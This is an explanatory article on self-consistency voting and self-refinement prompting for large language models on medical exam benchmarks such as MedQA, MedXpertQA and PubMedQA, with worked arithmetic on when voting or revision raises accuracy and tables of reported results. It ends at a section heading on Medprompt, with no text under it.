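# Self-refinement and self-consistency prompting in medical reasoning: when extra inference-time work helps and when it does not

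## What are self-consistency and self-refinement, and which medical questions are they tested on?

Self-consistency and self-refinement are techniques for getting a better answer from a large language model without retraining it. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times, and the most frequent answer becomes the final one. In self-refinement, the model answers once, criticises its answer and then revises it. Both use extra computation while the model is answering, a stage researchers call inference time or test time. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) covers the wider family of such techniques, now called "test-time scaling".

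Medical exams are convenient for testing self-consistency and self-refinement because there are thousands of questions, each has an official answer, and a program can mark the results.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token and adds it to the text. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token, so repeating the question should produce the same answer. Sampling instead picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Because each token depends on the ones before it, one different pick early in the answer can lead to a different diagnosis.

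Temperature, written T, sets how far the draws stray from the favourite. The model divides each score z by T before converting the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. If they are 60%, 30% and 10% for three candidate tokens, they become about 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

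The other component is chain-of-thought, which is step-by-step reasoning written before the answer. In direct answering, the model gives only the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked examples with written reasoning into the prompt, and the model imitated their format. This more than doubled the largest models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Models well below about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) did not benefit.

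They also tried to find out why it worked. When the model printed a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra computation without the words, it did about as well as when it answered directly. The same was true when the reasoning came after the answer. The steps apparently have to carry content and come before the answer. Worked examples later turned out to be optional. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that a simple instruction like "Let's think step by step" can produce the same behaviour.

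In early medical tests, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, saw no improvement from chain-of-thought over direct answering when they ran Google's Flan-PaLM on three medical question sets. They suspected that a single sampled line of reasoning may not be the best of the many that can lead towards an answer, so they turned to voting.

### Self-consistency

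An invented exam question can illustrate both methods. A 52-year-old woman has had kidney stones twice and feels tired. Blood tests show high calcium and high parathyroid hormone, which raises blood calcium. What is the most likely cause: (A) an overactive parathyroid gland, (B) cancer that has spread to bone, (C) too much vitamin D, or (D) sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease? The answer is A. The other three conditions raise calcium in other ways, and a healthy parathyroid gland responds by releasing less hormone, so the hormone level would be low. A model that considers only the calcium could easily choose B.

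Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed a procedure with three steps:

1. Prompt the model to reason step by step before answering.
2. Sample m outputs from that same prompt, at a temperature above zero.
3. Read the final answer off each output, ignore the reasoning, and return the answer that occurs most often.

If aᵢ is the answer in output i, the method returns the a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For example, if five samples on the calcium question give A, B, A, D and A, the vote returns A. One of the five answers was cancer, so taking only a single sample could have given that answer instead.

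The method rests on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on a final answer more often than faulty ones do. This may not hold for a given question. If most samples overlook the hormone and choose B, the method returns B, and the apparent consensus makes the wrong answer look well supported.

Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model. For PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, voting raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gain was much smaller on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.7%. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so it is closer in form to a medical exam than GSM8K is.

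They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its own output, adjusted for length. Accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same, at 74.1%, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. Other methods that rely on a model to judge its own work may have the same problem.

Voting requires answers that a program can compare. This is easy with multiple-choice exams, where every output ends in one of a few letters, but free-text diagnoses would need a rule for deciding when two of them agree. Singhal and colleagues could apply the method to medical exams with no change except using 11 samples.

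### Self-refinement

The best-known version of self-refinement comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. One model plays every part, guided by three different prompts:

1. Answer: the model reads the question and writes a first draft.
2. Critique: the model reads the question and its latest draft and writes feedback.
3. Stop or go on: the loop ends if the feedback signals that the draft is good enough, or after a preset number of rounds.
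4. Revise: the model reads the question together with all earlier drafts and feedback, writes a new draft, and returns to step 2.

The last draft is the output. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds and kept the earlier drafts in the prompt so the model would not repeat a mistake it had already corrected.

On the calcium question, the model might first choose B, reasoning that cancer often raises calcium. Its critique is that this draft doesn't explain the high parathyroid hormone, which cancer in the bone should have suppressed. The model changes its answer to A, finds no fault in a second critique, and stops. It might also start with the correct answer, A, criticize its draft for not ruling out cancer, and change to B. Whether self-refinement raises accuracy depends on how often each kind of change happens.

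In the original results, self-refinement improved scores by an average of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. But in most of those tasks a draft can be better or worse by degrees, as when making a chat reply more engaging, rewriting a review with the opposite sentiment, or speeding up code. On maths problems, the scores of the three models tested barely changed, going from 64.1% to 64.1%, from 74.8% to 75.0% and from 92.9% to 93.1%. The problem was the critique, as ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good. A medical exam question with one right option has more in common with those maths problems than with a chat reply, so the average improvement is a poor guide to how well self-refinement works in medicine.

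Feedback quality mattered even on tasks better suited to self-refinement. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with no feedback.

Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) tested a version of this loop on medical exam questions in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* They first told the model to act as a board-certified physician, reason step by step and give a letter. A second prompt told it to act as a critical reviewer and check its previous reasoning and answer for factual errors and logical flaws. The model had to either accept its answer, which ended the loop, or give new reasoning and a new letter. Critique and revision thus happened in one call, whereas Self-Refine uses two. The loop could run for up to ten rounds. If the model never accepted an answer, which was rare, Zhan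 and colleagues also computed a majority vote over all the answers it had given. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, accepted its first answer on more than 85% of the questions in each set.

### Parallel and serial work, inside and outside information

Voting uses independent samples, so a computer can generate them in parallel, and a bad start in one does not affect the others. Refinement is serial because each step starts from the previous step's output, including any errors in it.

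Self-consistency and self-refinement also use information differently. A vote counts only the final answers, so one sample that notices the decisive hormone level loses to four that miss it. A vote also cannot return an answer that no sample gave. A revision can, and it can act on a single observation, whether that observation is right or wrong. Some methods combine the two. In ensemble refinement, for example, the model reads several of its own sampled answers, writes a refined one, and repeats this to produce several refined answers for a vote.

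Refinement depends heavily on where the critique gets its information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, used the term "intrinsic self-correction" for cases where the model relies only on its own abilities. External feedback can come from people, other models, software tools or retrieved documents. It can also come from the answer key, which some early studies used to decide when to stop refining.

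With the answer key, self-correction raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without it, one round of self-correction lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy to 38.1%, and that of GPT-4, the stronger model, from 82.0% to 79.5%. The gain with the key is less impressive than it looks, because blind guessing could produce most of it. Each question has five options, and the key protects every answer that is already right, so two guesses among the four remaining options would repair half of the wrong answers and raise accuracy to about 88%.

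These results are from 2023 models, and the distinction between answering and self-correcting has since become less clear. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models could recover from errors planted in their chain-of-thought within the same response, without a separate request for a critique. Even models without special training for reasoning did so. The strongest current systems are reasoning models, trained to produce a long chain of thought on their own before they answer, and this already includes some checking.

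### The question sets

Studies of both methods use a small group of public question sets. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, assembled one of these, MedQA, from real and practice questions for medical licensing exams. Its English part comes from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Many of the questions describe a patient in a long paragraph and ask for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the underlying mechanism. The researchers randomly removed one wrong option from each question, leaving four. Some studies use a harder version with five options. Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% with four options and 62.0% with five.

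*MedMCQA* (Pal and colleagues, 2022) is a far larger set drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, covering 21 subjects. *HEAD-QA* (Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2019) uses Spain's yearly exams for specialist posts in its health system. Only about a sixth of its questions come from the doctors' exam, and the rest come from exams for nurses, pharmacists, psychologists, biologists and chemists. *HEAD-QA v2* (Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2025) enlarges the set. In its tests, accuracy depended mainly on the model's size and reasoning ability, and elaborate inference strategies added little. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a general knowledge test. Medical studies use six of its subjects: anatomy, clinical knowledge, professional medicine, medical genetics, college medicine and college biology.

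*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes its questions from the titles of research papers, such as whether statins before heart surgery reduce a certain arrhythmia afterwards. The model reads the abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. Always answering yes would be right 55.2% of the time. Some studies remove the whole abstract, a variant that *SEMA-RAG* (2026) labels PubMedQA\*. The model must then recall the answer or search the literature, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

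Newer question sets were built because models had become too good at the old ones. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) introduced MedBullets in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* and put its difficulty near that of Steps 2 and 3 of the US exam. The questions come from social-media posts dating from April 2022 onwards, so they are less likely to be in models' training data, as *Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks* (2024) points out. The set has about 300 questions according to *MedPAIR* (2025), so a gain of one percentage point is about three more correct answers.

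Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MedXpertQA*, went furthest in selecting difficult questions. They began with 37,543 questions from licensing exams, specialty board exams and other professional sources, and kept 4,460, of which a little over half are text only. They put each question to a group of basic models four times and discarded it if any one model was right every time. They then dropped questions that people had found easy, based on records of their answers. Language models then reworded the remaining questions and added wrong options, giving text questions up to ten choices. The first filter matters for voting because it removed the questions on which a basic model's repeated answers reliably agree and are correct.

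| Set | Origin | Size | Options | What the model sees | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English) | US licensing exam | 12,723, of which 1,273 for testing | 4 (or 5) | Question and options | Jin and colleagues |
| MedMCQA | Indian entrance exams | About 194,000; 4,183 in the development split | 4 | Question and options | Pal and colleagues; Zuo and colleagues |
| HEAD-QA | Spanish specialist exams | 6,765, of which 2,742 for testing; over 12,000 in version 2 | 4 or 5 | Question and options | Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez; Correa-Guillén and colleagues |
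| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 1,000 expert-labelled, of which 500 for testing | Yes, no, maybe | Question and abstract without its conclusion | Jin and colleagues |
| MMLU, medical parts | Six subjects of a general test | 1,089 | 4 | Question and options | Zuo and colleagues; *SEMA-RAG* |
| MedBullets | Online USMLE-style questions | 298 | 4 or 5 | Question and options | *MedPAIR*; *Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks* |
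| MedXpertQA, text part | US licensing and specialty board exams | 2,450 | 10 | Question and options | Zuo and colleagues |

Some studies use only part of a question set. Zhan and colleagues tested on 244 HeadQA questions, whereas the official test split has 2,742.

### Which sets still leave room for improvement

MedQA leaves little room for improvement. The best system of 2020 answered 36.7% of its English questions correctly. In April 2026, o1 led Vals AI's public leaderboard, *MedQA* (2026), with 96.5%, and several other models scored above 96%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new releases. A prompting method could add at most about three and a half points to the top score. The medical parts of MMLU leave similarly little room, as Zuo and colleagues cite 99% on medical genetics for o1-preview, a model from 2024. HEAD-QA is not far behind, as GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 91.4%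 on the subset that Zhan and colleagues used.

PubMedQA scores are comparatively low, but they may have little room to rise. A single human annotator given the same truncated abstract agreed with the official answers 78.0% of the time, and Flan-PaLM had reached 79.0% by 2023. Singhal and colleagues took this as a sign of a built-in ceiling, which is partly due to disputable labels.

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compares 61 models across several question sets. The average score was 78.4% on MedQA, 65.6% on MedMCQA and about 24% on MedXpertQA. Many of the models are small, so these averages understate what the best models can do. On MedBullets, adding a fifth answer option and shuffling the order lowered accuracy, most of all for smaller models and those with lower confidence in their answers.

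MedXpertQA leaves the most room for improvement, though less than it once did. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on MedXpertQA Expert 2450* (2026), a page that collects reported scores, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 72% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 66% in May 2026. It also has a second entry for Gemini 3.1 Pro at 58.9%, 13 points lower on the same questions. The data company Mercor reports that newer models score between 74% and 84% on the half of MedXpertQA that includes images, but only 62% to 65% on its own extension of the set. The new questions may be harder. The models may also have seen the public questions during training, which would have inflated their scores on them.

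## What must be true for a vote or a revision to raise accuracy?

A vote raises accuracy if the right answer is already the model's most frequent one on enough questions. A revision raises accuracy if it repairs more answers than it spoils. Short arithmetic can be used to make both conditions exact and to show why the same method can raise accuracy on one question set and lower it on another.

### Voting against a single tempting wrong answer

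Suppose each sample has probability p of answering a given question correctly, every wrong sample picks the same wrong option, and the samples are independent. On the calcium question, the two competing options might be the parathyroid gland and cancer. A vote over five samples is right when at least three of them are right, which has probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each of five independent votes is correct with probability p, the majority is correct with probability 0.68 when p = 0.6 and 0.32 when p = 0.4. With eleven votes, these probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and they approach 1 and 0 as the number of votes grows. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result about juries in 1785. Voting makes the more likely answer even more likely to be chosen, even if its lead is small or it is wrong.

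A question set contains both kinds of question. For example, a set of 100 might have p = 0.9 on 60 questions, 0.6 on 10 and 0.4 on 30. The table gives the expected number of correct answers for this set.

| Questions | One sample | Five votes | Eleven votes | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with p = 0.9 | 54.0 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 60 |
| 10 with p = 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 30 with p = 0.4 | 12.0 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 0 |
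| All 100 | 72.0 | 75.8 | 74.9 | 70 |

The first five votes produce nearly all the possible gain on the 60 easy questions. Later votes mainly affect the other 40, where the wrong answer leads on three times as many questions as the right one. By about 40 votes, the number Wang and colleagues used in the original experiments, accuracy is back to roughly 72%. With still more votes, it approaches the share of questions on which the right answer leads, so very heavy voting helps only if that share is larger than the average p.

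Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) observed this rise and fall in accuracy in practice in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* They had GPT-3.5 choose one of four verdicts for each of 500 factual claims, and varied the number of calls from 2 to 1,000. On one claim, a single call was right 67% of the time, so voting settled on the right verdict. On another, a single call gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so with enough calls the vote almost always returned the wrong one.

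They also analysed a set of two-option questions, some easy (p above one half) and some hard (p below one half). As votes are added, accuracy rises and then falls if p is further from one half for the easy questions than for the hard ones, so that the easy ones settle in fewer votes, and if there are enough easy questions for the early gains on them to exceed the early losses on the hard ones. With p at 0.9 for easy questions and 0.4 for hard ones, more than 40% of the questions must be easy. Otherwise accuracy falls from the start. (The preprint's theorem has the inequality for the share of easy questions reversed, but the recurrence in its proof gives the version here.) If the hard questions settle first, as with p at 0.65 and 0.1, accuracy can dip before it climbs.

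Voting can raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option, graduate-level science questions. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. A few large gains, of up to 66 and 70 points on single questions, outweighed many smaller losses. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), voting raised gpt-4.1-nano's accuracy overall but lowered it by 9 points on a group of hard GPQA questions, which the model answered correctly only about 13% of the time.

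### Four options or ten

A gain of 70 points on one question requires at least two wrong options. With only one, the right answer leads only when p is above 0.5, which leaves less than 50 points to gain. With four options, the right answer can lead without a majority, because it needs only more votes than the most common wrong answer. It always leads when p is above 0.5 and never when p is below 0.25. In between, the result depends on how the votes are spread among the wrong answers.

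When p = 0.4 and the three wrong options have probability 0.2 each, five votes raise accuracy from 40% to about 51%, with ties broken at random, and accuracy approaches 100% as more votes are added. If one wrong option instead has all of the remaining 0.6, five votes lower accuracy to 32%. So whether voting helps on a question in this middle range depends on how the wrong answers are distributed as well as on p.

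*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. The experiment drew eight answers per question from several open-weight models. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, evenly spread errors would match 33% of the time, but for two sizes of the Qwen3 model they matched 61% to 77% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a general test with ten options, an even spread would give 11%, and the measured figures were 59% to 77%.

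Those errors are very concentrated. With four options, a match rate of 66% would result if 80% of the wrong samples chose the same wrong option and the rest split evenly between the other two. The right option would then need p above about 0.44 to lead, which is much closer to the 0.5 needed against a single wrong option than to the 0.25 needed if errors were spread evenly. The ten options of MedXpertQA may therefore help a vote less than their number suggests, since one well-written distractor can attract most of the wrong answers.

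Qwen3 can run with written reasoning on or off, so Althoubi could compare each model with itself. Turning reasoning on made the wrong answers match more often on all five question sets. It also reduced the average share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. Those are the questions where matching wrong answers can do damage, so the two effects roughly cancelled out in overall accuracy.

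### Correlated errors

If p were 0.72 on all 100 questions, five votes would raise accuracy from 72% to 86%, and more votes would take it towards 100%. The mixed set in the table has the same average p but reaches only 75.8%, because its errors are correlated. Samples are independent for any given question, but not across the whole set, where a wrong sample suggests that the question is hard and that the next sample for it will probably be wrong too.

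Let ρ be the correlation between the correctness of two samples, which is 0 for independent votes and 1 for identical ones. With average accuracy p and N votes, the variance of the share of correct votes is

p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that the variance of the average vote does not shrink to zero as N grows. It levels off at p(1 − p)ρ. The N votes are equivalent to N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the 100-question example, ρ is about 0.26, so five votes are equivalent to about two and a half independent votes, and adding more votes can never bring the equivalent above four.

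Different models also make correlated errors, which limits the benefit of polling them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models judge the same items and found that the panel carried as much information as about 2.2 independent votes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) tested a majority vote among Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on stock-trading calls. For three voters that are each right with probability p, majority accuracy falls from 3p² − 2p³ when they are independent to p when they are identical. Independent voters would have reached 64.9% accuracy. The three models reached 59.9%, about what one model would get alone, and the correlation between them (ρ) was 0.96.

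Choosing better models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In a multiple-choice test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. This comparison somewhat disfavors voting, because the vote included 14 weaker models and the best model isn't known before the test. However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

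Multiple-choice questions add another source of correlation between samples because models tend to choose options in certain positions. Shuffling the options for each sample can weaken this correlation.

### Repairing and spoiling answers

For self-refinement, let a be the accuracy of the first answers, c the repair rate and h the spoil rate. The repair rate is a share of the wrong first answers, and the spoil rate a share of the right ones. Accuracy after revision is

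a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

The first term counts the right answers that survive and the second the wrong answers that revision fixes. The change in accuracy is (1 − a)c − ah, so revision gains only if

c/h > a/(1 − a)

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that the first formula is an accounting identity, not a theory. It holds exactly for any set of questions whose answers are marked right or wrong before and after revision. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, independently derived the same threshold as a rule for when to keep revising.

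The threshold rises steeply with accuracy. When half of the first answers are right, the repair rate only has to exceed the spoil rate. At 88% accuracy, there are more than seven right answers for every wrong one, so the repair rate must be more than seven times the spoil rate. The last column below shows what happens to four models that all repair 30% of their wrong answers and spoil 5% of their right ones.

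| First-answer accuracy | c/h needed to break even | Accuracy after revision if c = 30% and h = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 62.5% |
| 75% | 3 | 78.8% |
| 88% | 7.3 | 87.2% |
| 95% | 19 | 91.8% |

At 95%, a spoil rate above 1 in 19 guarantees a loss even if revision repairs every wrong answer.

Equivalently, a must be below c/(c + h), which is 85.7% in the table. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that if c and h stay constant, repeated revision moves accuracy towards c/(c + h) wherever it starts. With the table's values, accuracy would rise towards 85.7% from a start of 50% and fall towards it from a start of 95%. Their predicted curves fitted five rounds of revision well across eight models and eight question sets.

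### What this predicts for strong and weak models

A stronger model has more right answers to spoil in revision and fewer wrong ones to repair. GPT-4o scored 91.4% on the HEAD-QA questions that Zhan and colleagues used, so revision would raise its accuracy only if it repaired wrong answers at more than ten times the rate it spoiled right ones. The 61 models in *Medmarks* averaged about 24% on MedXpertQA, so a typical model could spoil right answers there at three times the rate it repairs wrong ones and still gain very slightly in accuracy.

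A model that is already accurate can still gain from revision if it rarely abandons a right answer. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often models corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones on the full MMLU test. GPT-4 Turbo corrected half of its wrong answers but abandoned 11.6% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.3%. Qwen-Max corrected only 11.6% of its wrong answers but abandoned just 0.8% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.0%. Because both models started with far more right answers than wrong ones, keeping right answers mattered more than correcting wrong ones.

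A weak model can spoil a much larger share of its right answers than a strong one and still gain accuracy from revision. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, went from 17.4% to 43.0% on the GSM8K maths problems while spoiling 19.1% of its right answers. The starting score looks suspiciously low, since Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% for the older Llama3-8B on the same test. Some of the apparent repairs may be answers that the marking program could not read the first time. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes this problem. The program marks an unreadable first answer as wrong, then counts a tidier second answer as a correction even if the model's choice never changed.

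Strong models may also gain less because, as *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes, they make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to fix on a second look. In its tests, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% for the stronger DeepSeek model. Medical questions seldom depend on arithmetic, so the finding applies to them only loosely. But a misread lab value is plausibly easier to fix than a fact the model never learned, and a strong model's remaining errors may come mostly from such gaps in knowledge.

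Average accuracy is a much poorer guide for voting. A model that scores 70% because it has a 0.7 chance of answering each question correctly would approach 100% with enough votes. Another model could score 70% by always getting the same 70% of questions right and the rest wrong, and voting would change nothing. Strong models should generally gain little, because they already answer most questions correctly nearly every time, and weak models should lose accuracy on questions where their most common answer is wrong. Voting helps most on questions where the right answer is the most common one but the model still often gives others, and a model at any level of accuracy may have many or few of those.

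### Repair and spoil rates are not fixed

The bookkeeping is exact after the fact. Trouble starts when someone measures c and h once and uses them to predict another result.

The wording of the revision prompt affects both how often a model repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Yang and colleagues tried three prompts on Llama3-8B and averaged the results over three tests. Asking the question again repaired 29.3% of wrong answers and spoiled 9.1% of right ones. A prompt that told the model to look for errors repaired 48.7% but spoiled 32.2%, and one that encouraged confidence repaired 14.6% and spoiled 3.8%. By these averages, revision raises accuracy only when first-answer accuracy is below about 76% with the plain prompt, 60% with the error-finding prompt and 79% with the confidence prompt. Zhang found the same tendency on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. All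 five revision prompts lowered average accuracy there, and the more forceful ones added more spoiled answers than repaired ones.

The material in the prompt can also affect how often revision breaks correct work. When Reitich gave Llama 3.2 357 working computer programs that it had written and asked it to revise them, the model broke 28. It broke 100 when the prompt also contained material written by another model. Because the experiment included only working programs, it could not show how many faulty ones the extra material might have fixed.

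The rates also depend on the questions. In Reitich's arithmetic tests, rates pooled over easy and hard problems predicted accuracy to within about 1 point on the same mix. When the problems were all of one difficulty level, the average prediction error grew to 7 points, and using separate rates for each level roughly halved it. Applying rates from MedQA to MedXpertQA would therefore be risky.

The assumption of constant rates is less likely to hold over repeated rounds. Answers that are still wrong after one revision are likely to be harder to correct. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) also found that models got worse at recognising right answers that stayed in the correction loop. Yang and colleagues reported a good fit, but they used a simpler procedure in which the model saw only the question and its latest answer. Their result may not apply to Self-Refine,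 which keeps all the earlier drafts and critiques in view.

Many studies report only the accuracy before and after revision, which is not enough to work out how often revision repairs wrong answers or spoils right ones. Reitich works through a result from Huang and colleagues, in which revision reduced GPT-4's correct answers from 191 to 183 out of 200 maths problems. Revision must have spoiled eight more answers than it repaired, but it could have repaired none of the nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17. The first case would call for a better critic, and the second for a way to stop the model from changing right answers.

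## How much has voting changed accuracy on medical questions?

On US medical licensing exam questions, voting over several chain-of-thought answers has usually scored two to five percentage points higher than a single chain-of-thought answer from the same model. Published gains vary more widely, partly because many experiments compare voting with direct answering, which combines the effect of reasoning with the effect of answering many times. Separating the two effects requires scores from the same model for direct answering, a single chain-of-thought answer and a vote.

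### Codex, Llama-2 and Flan-PaLM

Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) reported all three in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*. Their strongest model at first was Codex, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model trained on text and code. They put five examples in the prompt and, for the vote, drew 100 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5.

| Question set | Direct answering | One chain-of-thought | Vote over 100 |
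|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 56.6% | 56.2% | 60.2% |
| MedMCQA (1,000 questions) | 56.6% | 52.0% | 59.7% |
| PubMedQA | 73.0% | 76.4% | 78.0% |

The vote beat a single chain-of-thought on all three sets, by 4.0, 7.7 and 1.6 points. Reasoning had lowered Codex's accuracy on MedMCQA by 4.6 points, so more than half of the 7.7-point gain there only made up for that loss. On MedQA, the vote raised Codex's accuracy to just over 60%, roughly the exam's pass mark.

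In an earlier experiment in the same paper, whether voting helped depended on the baseline. Liévin and colleagues asked InstructGPT, a related model tuned to follow instructions, each question in six ways, once directly and five times with different instructions to reason. They then took a vote over the six answers. On PubMedQA the vote scored 70.4%, which was 10.5 points above the average of the five reasoning prompts (59.9%) but 2.8 points below the direct prompt (73.2%). On MedMCQA the vote also scored between the reasoning prompts and the direct prompt. It beat both only on MedQA, with 50.0% against about 46%.

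In 2023 Liévin and colleagues added open models. Voting raised Llama-2's MedQA accuracy from 57.4% to 62.5% in the 70-billion-parameter version, with 50 samples, and from 40.0% to 46.7% in the 13-billion version, with 100. Vicuna 1.5, a 13-billion-parameter model built on Llama-2, scored 50.8% with one chain-of-thought and 50.4% with a vote over 100. The single answer came from greedy decoding and the votes from sampling at a temperature of 0.9, so the individual samples may have been less accurate than the single answer. Voting over 100 of Vicuna's direct answers moved its accuracy from 41.6% to 41.7%.

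Singhal and colleagues got a larger gain from only 11 samples. Flan-PaLM scored more than 7 points higher on MedQA with voting than with direct answering, and it also improved considerably on MedMCQA. Single chains of thought had brought no improvement, so practically all of these gains must come from the vote. But voting lowered accuracy on PubMedQA.

### Med-PaLM 2 and ensemble refinement

Google's next medical model repeated this pattern at a higher level of accuracy. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, took the newer PaLM 2, trained it further on medical questions and named the result Med-PaLM 2. They tested it with direct answering after five examples, with an 11-sample vote over chains of thought, and with ensemble refinement, a method they introduced in this paper:

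1. The model reads a few worked examples and the question, and writes 11 explanations, each with an answer, at a temperature above zero.
2. A program pastes all 11 into a new prompt, after the original examples and question, and the model writes a refined explanation and answer.
3. The model repeats the second step until there are 33 refined answers.
4. The most frequent refined answer is the final one.

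Each refinement can follow a single explanation that differs from the rest, even though its answer would be outvoted in a plain vote. However, all 33 refinements start from the same 11 texts, so their errors are likely to be correlated.

| Question set | Questions | Direct, five examples | Chain-of-thought with voting | Ensemble refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 79.7% | 83.7% | 85.4% |
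| PubMedQA | 500 | 79.2% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 71.3% | 71.5% | 72.3% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 265 | 88.3% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| MMLU medical genetics | 100 | 90.0% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| MMLU anatomy | 135 | 77.8% | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 272 | 95.2% | 93.4% | 92.3% |
| MMLU college biology | 144 | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |
| MMLU college medicine | 173 | 80.9% | 81.5% | 83.2% |

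Compared with direct answering, chain-of-thought with voting made a large gain only on MedQA, where accuracy rose 4.0 points, or about 51 questions. Accuracy fell 5.2 points on PubMedQA, or 26 questions, and rose 0.2 points on MedMCQA, the biggest set. Both methods average 84.1% when the nine sets are weighted equally.

Most of the MMLU differences amount to a handful of questions. In professional medicine, direct answering got 259 questions right and 13 wrong (95.2%), which left little room for improvement. Voting got five fewer right than direct answering, and ensemble refinement got three fewer than voting.

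Ensemble refinement beat the plain vote on eight of the nine sets and averaged 85.5%. It also used 44 calls to the model, compared with 11 for the plain vote, and 33 of the 44 each took 11 explanations as input. There is no result for a plain vote over 44 samples, so some of the advantage could come from the extra sampling.

The table also has no column for a single chain-of-thought run, so its scores mix the effect of voting with the effect of reasoning. A further result on PubMedQA separates the two. Singhal and colleagues rewrote the prompt, using questions outside the test set to choose the wording. With the new prompt, a single run scored 79.8% and an 11-sample vote scored 81.8%. Voting therefore added about 2 points, or ten questions, and the earlier loss came largely from the reasoning prompt.

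### Medprompt and shuffled options

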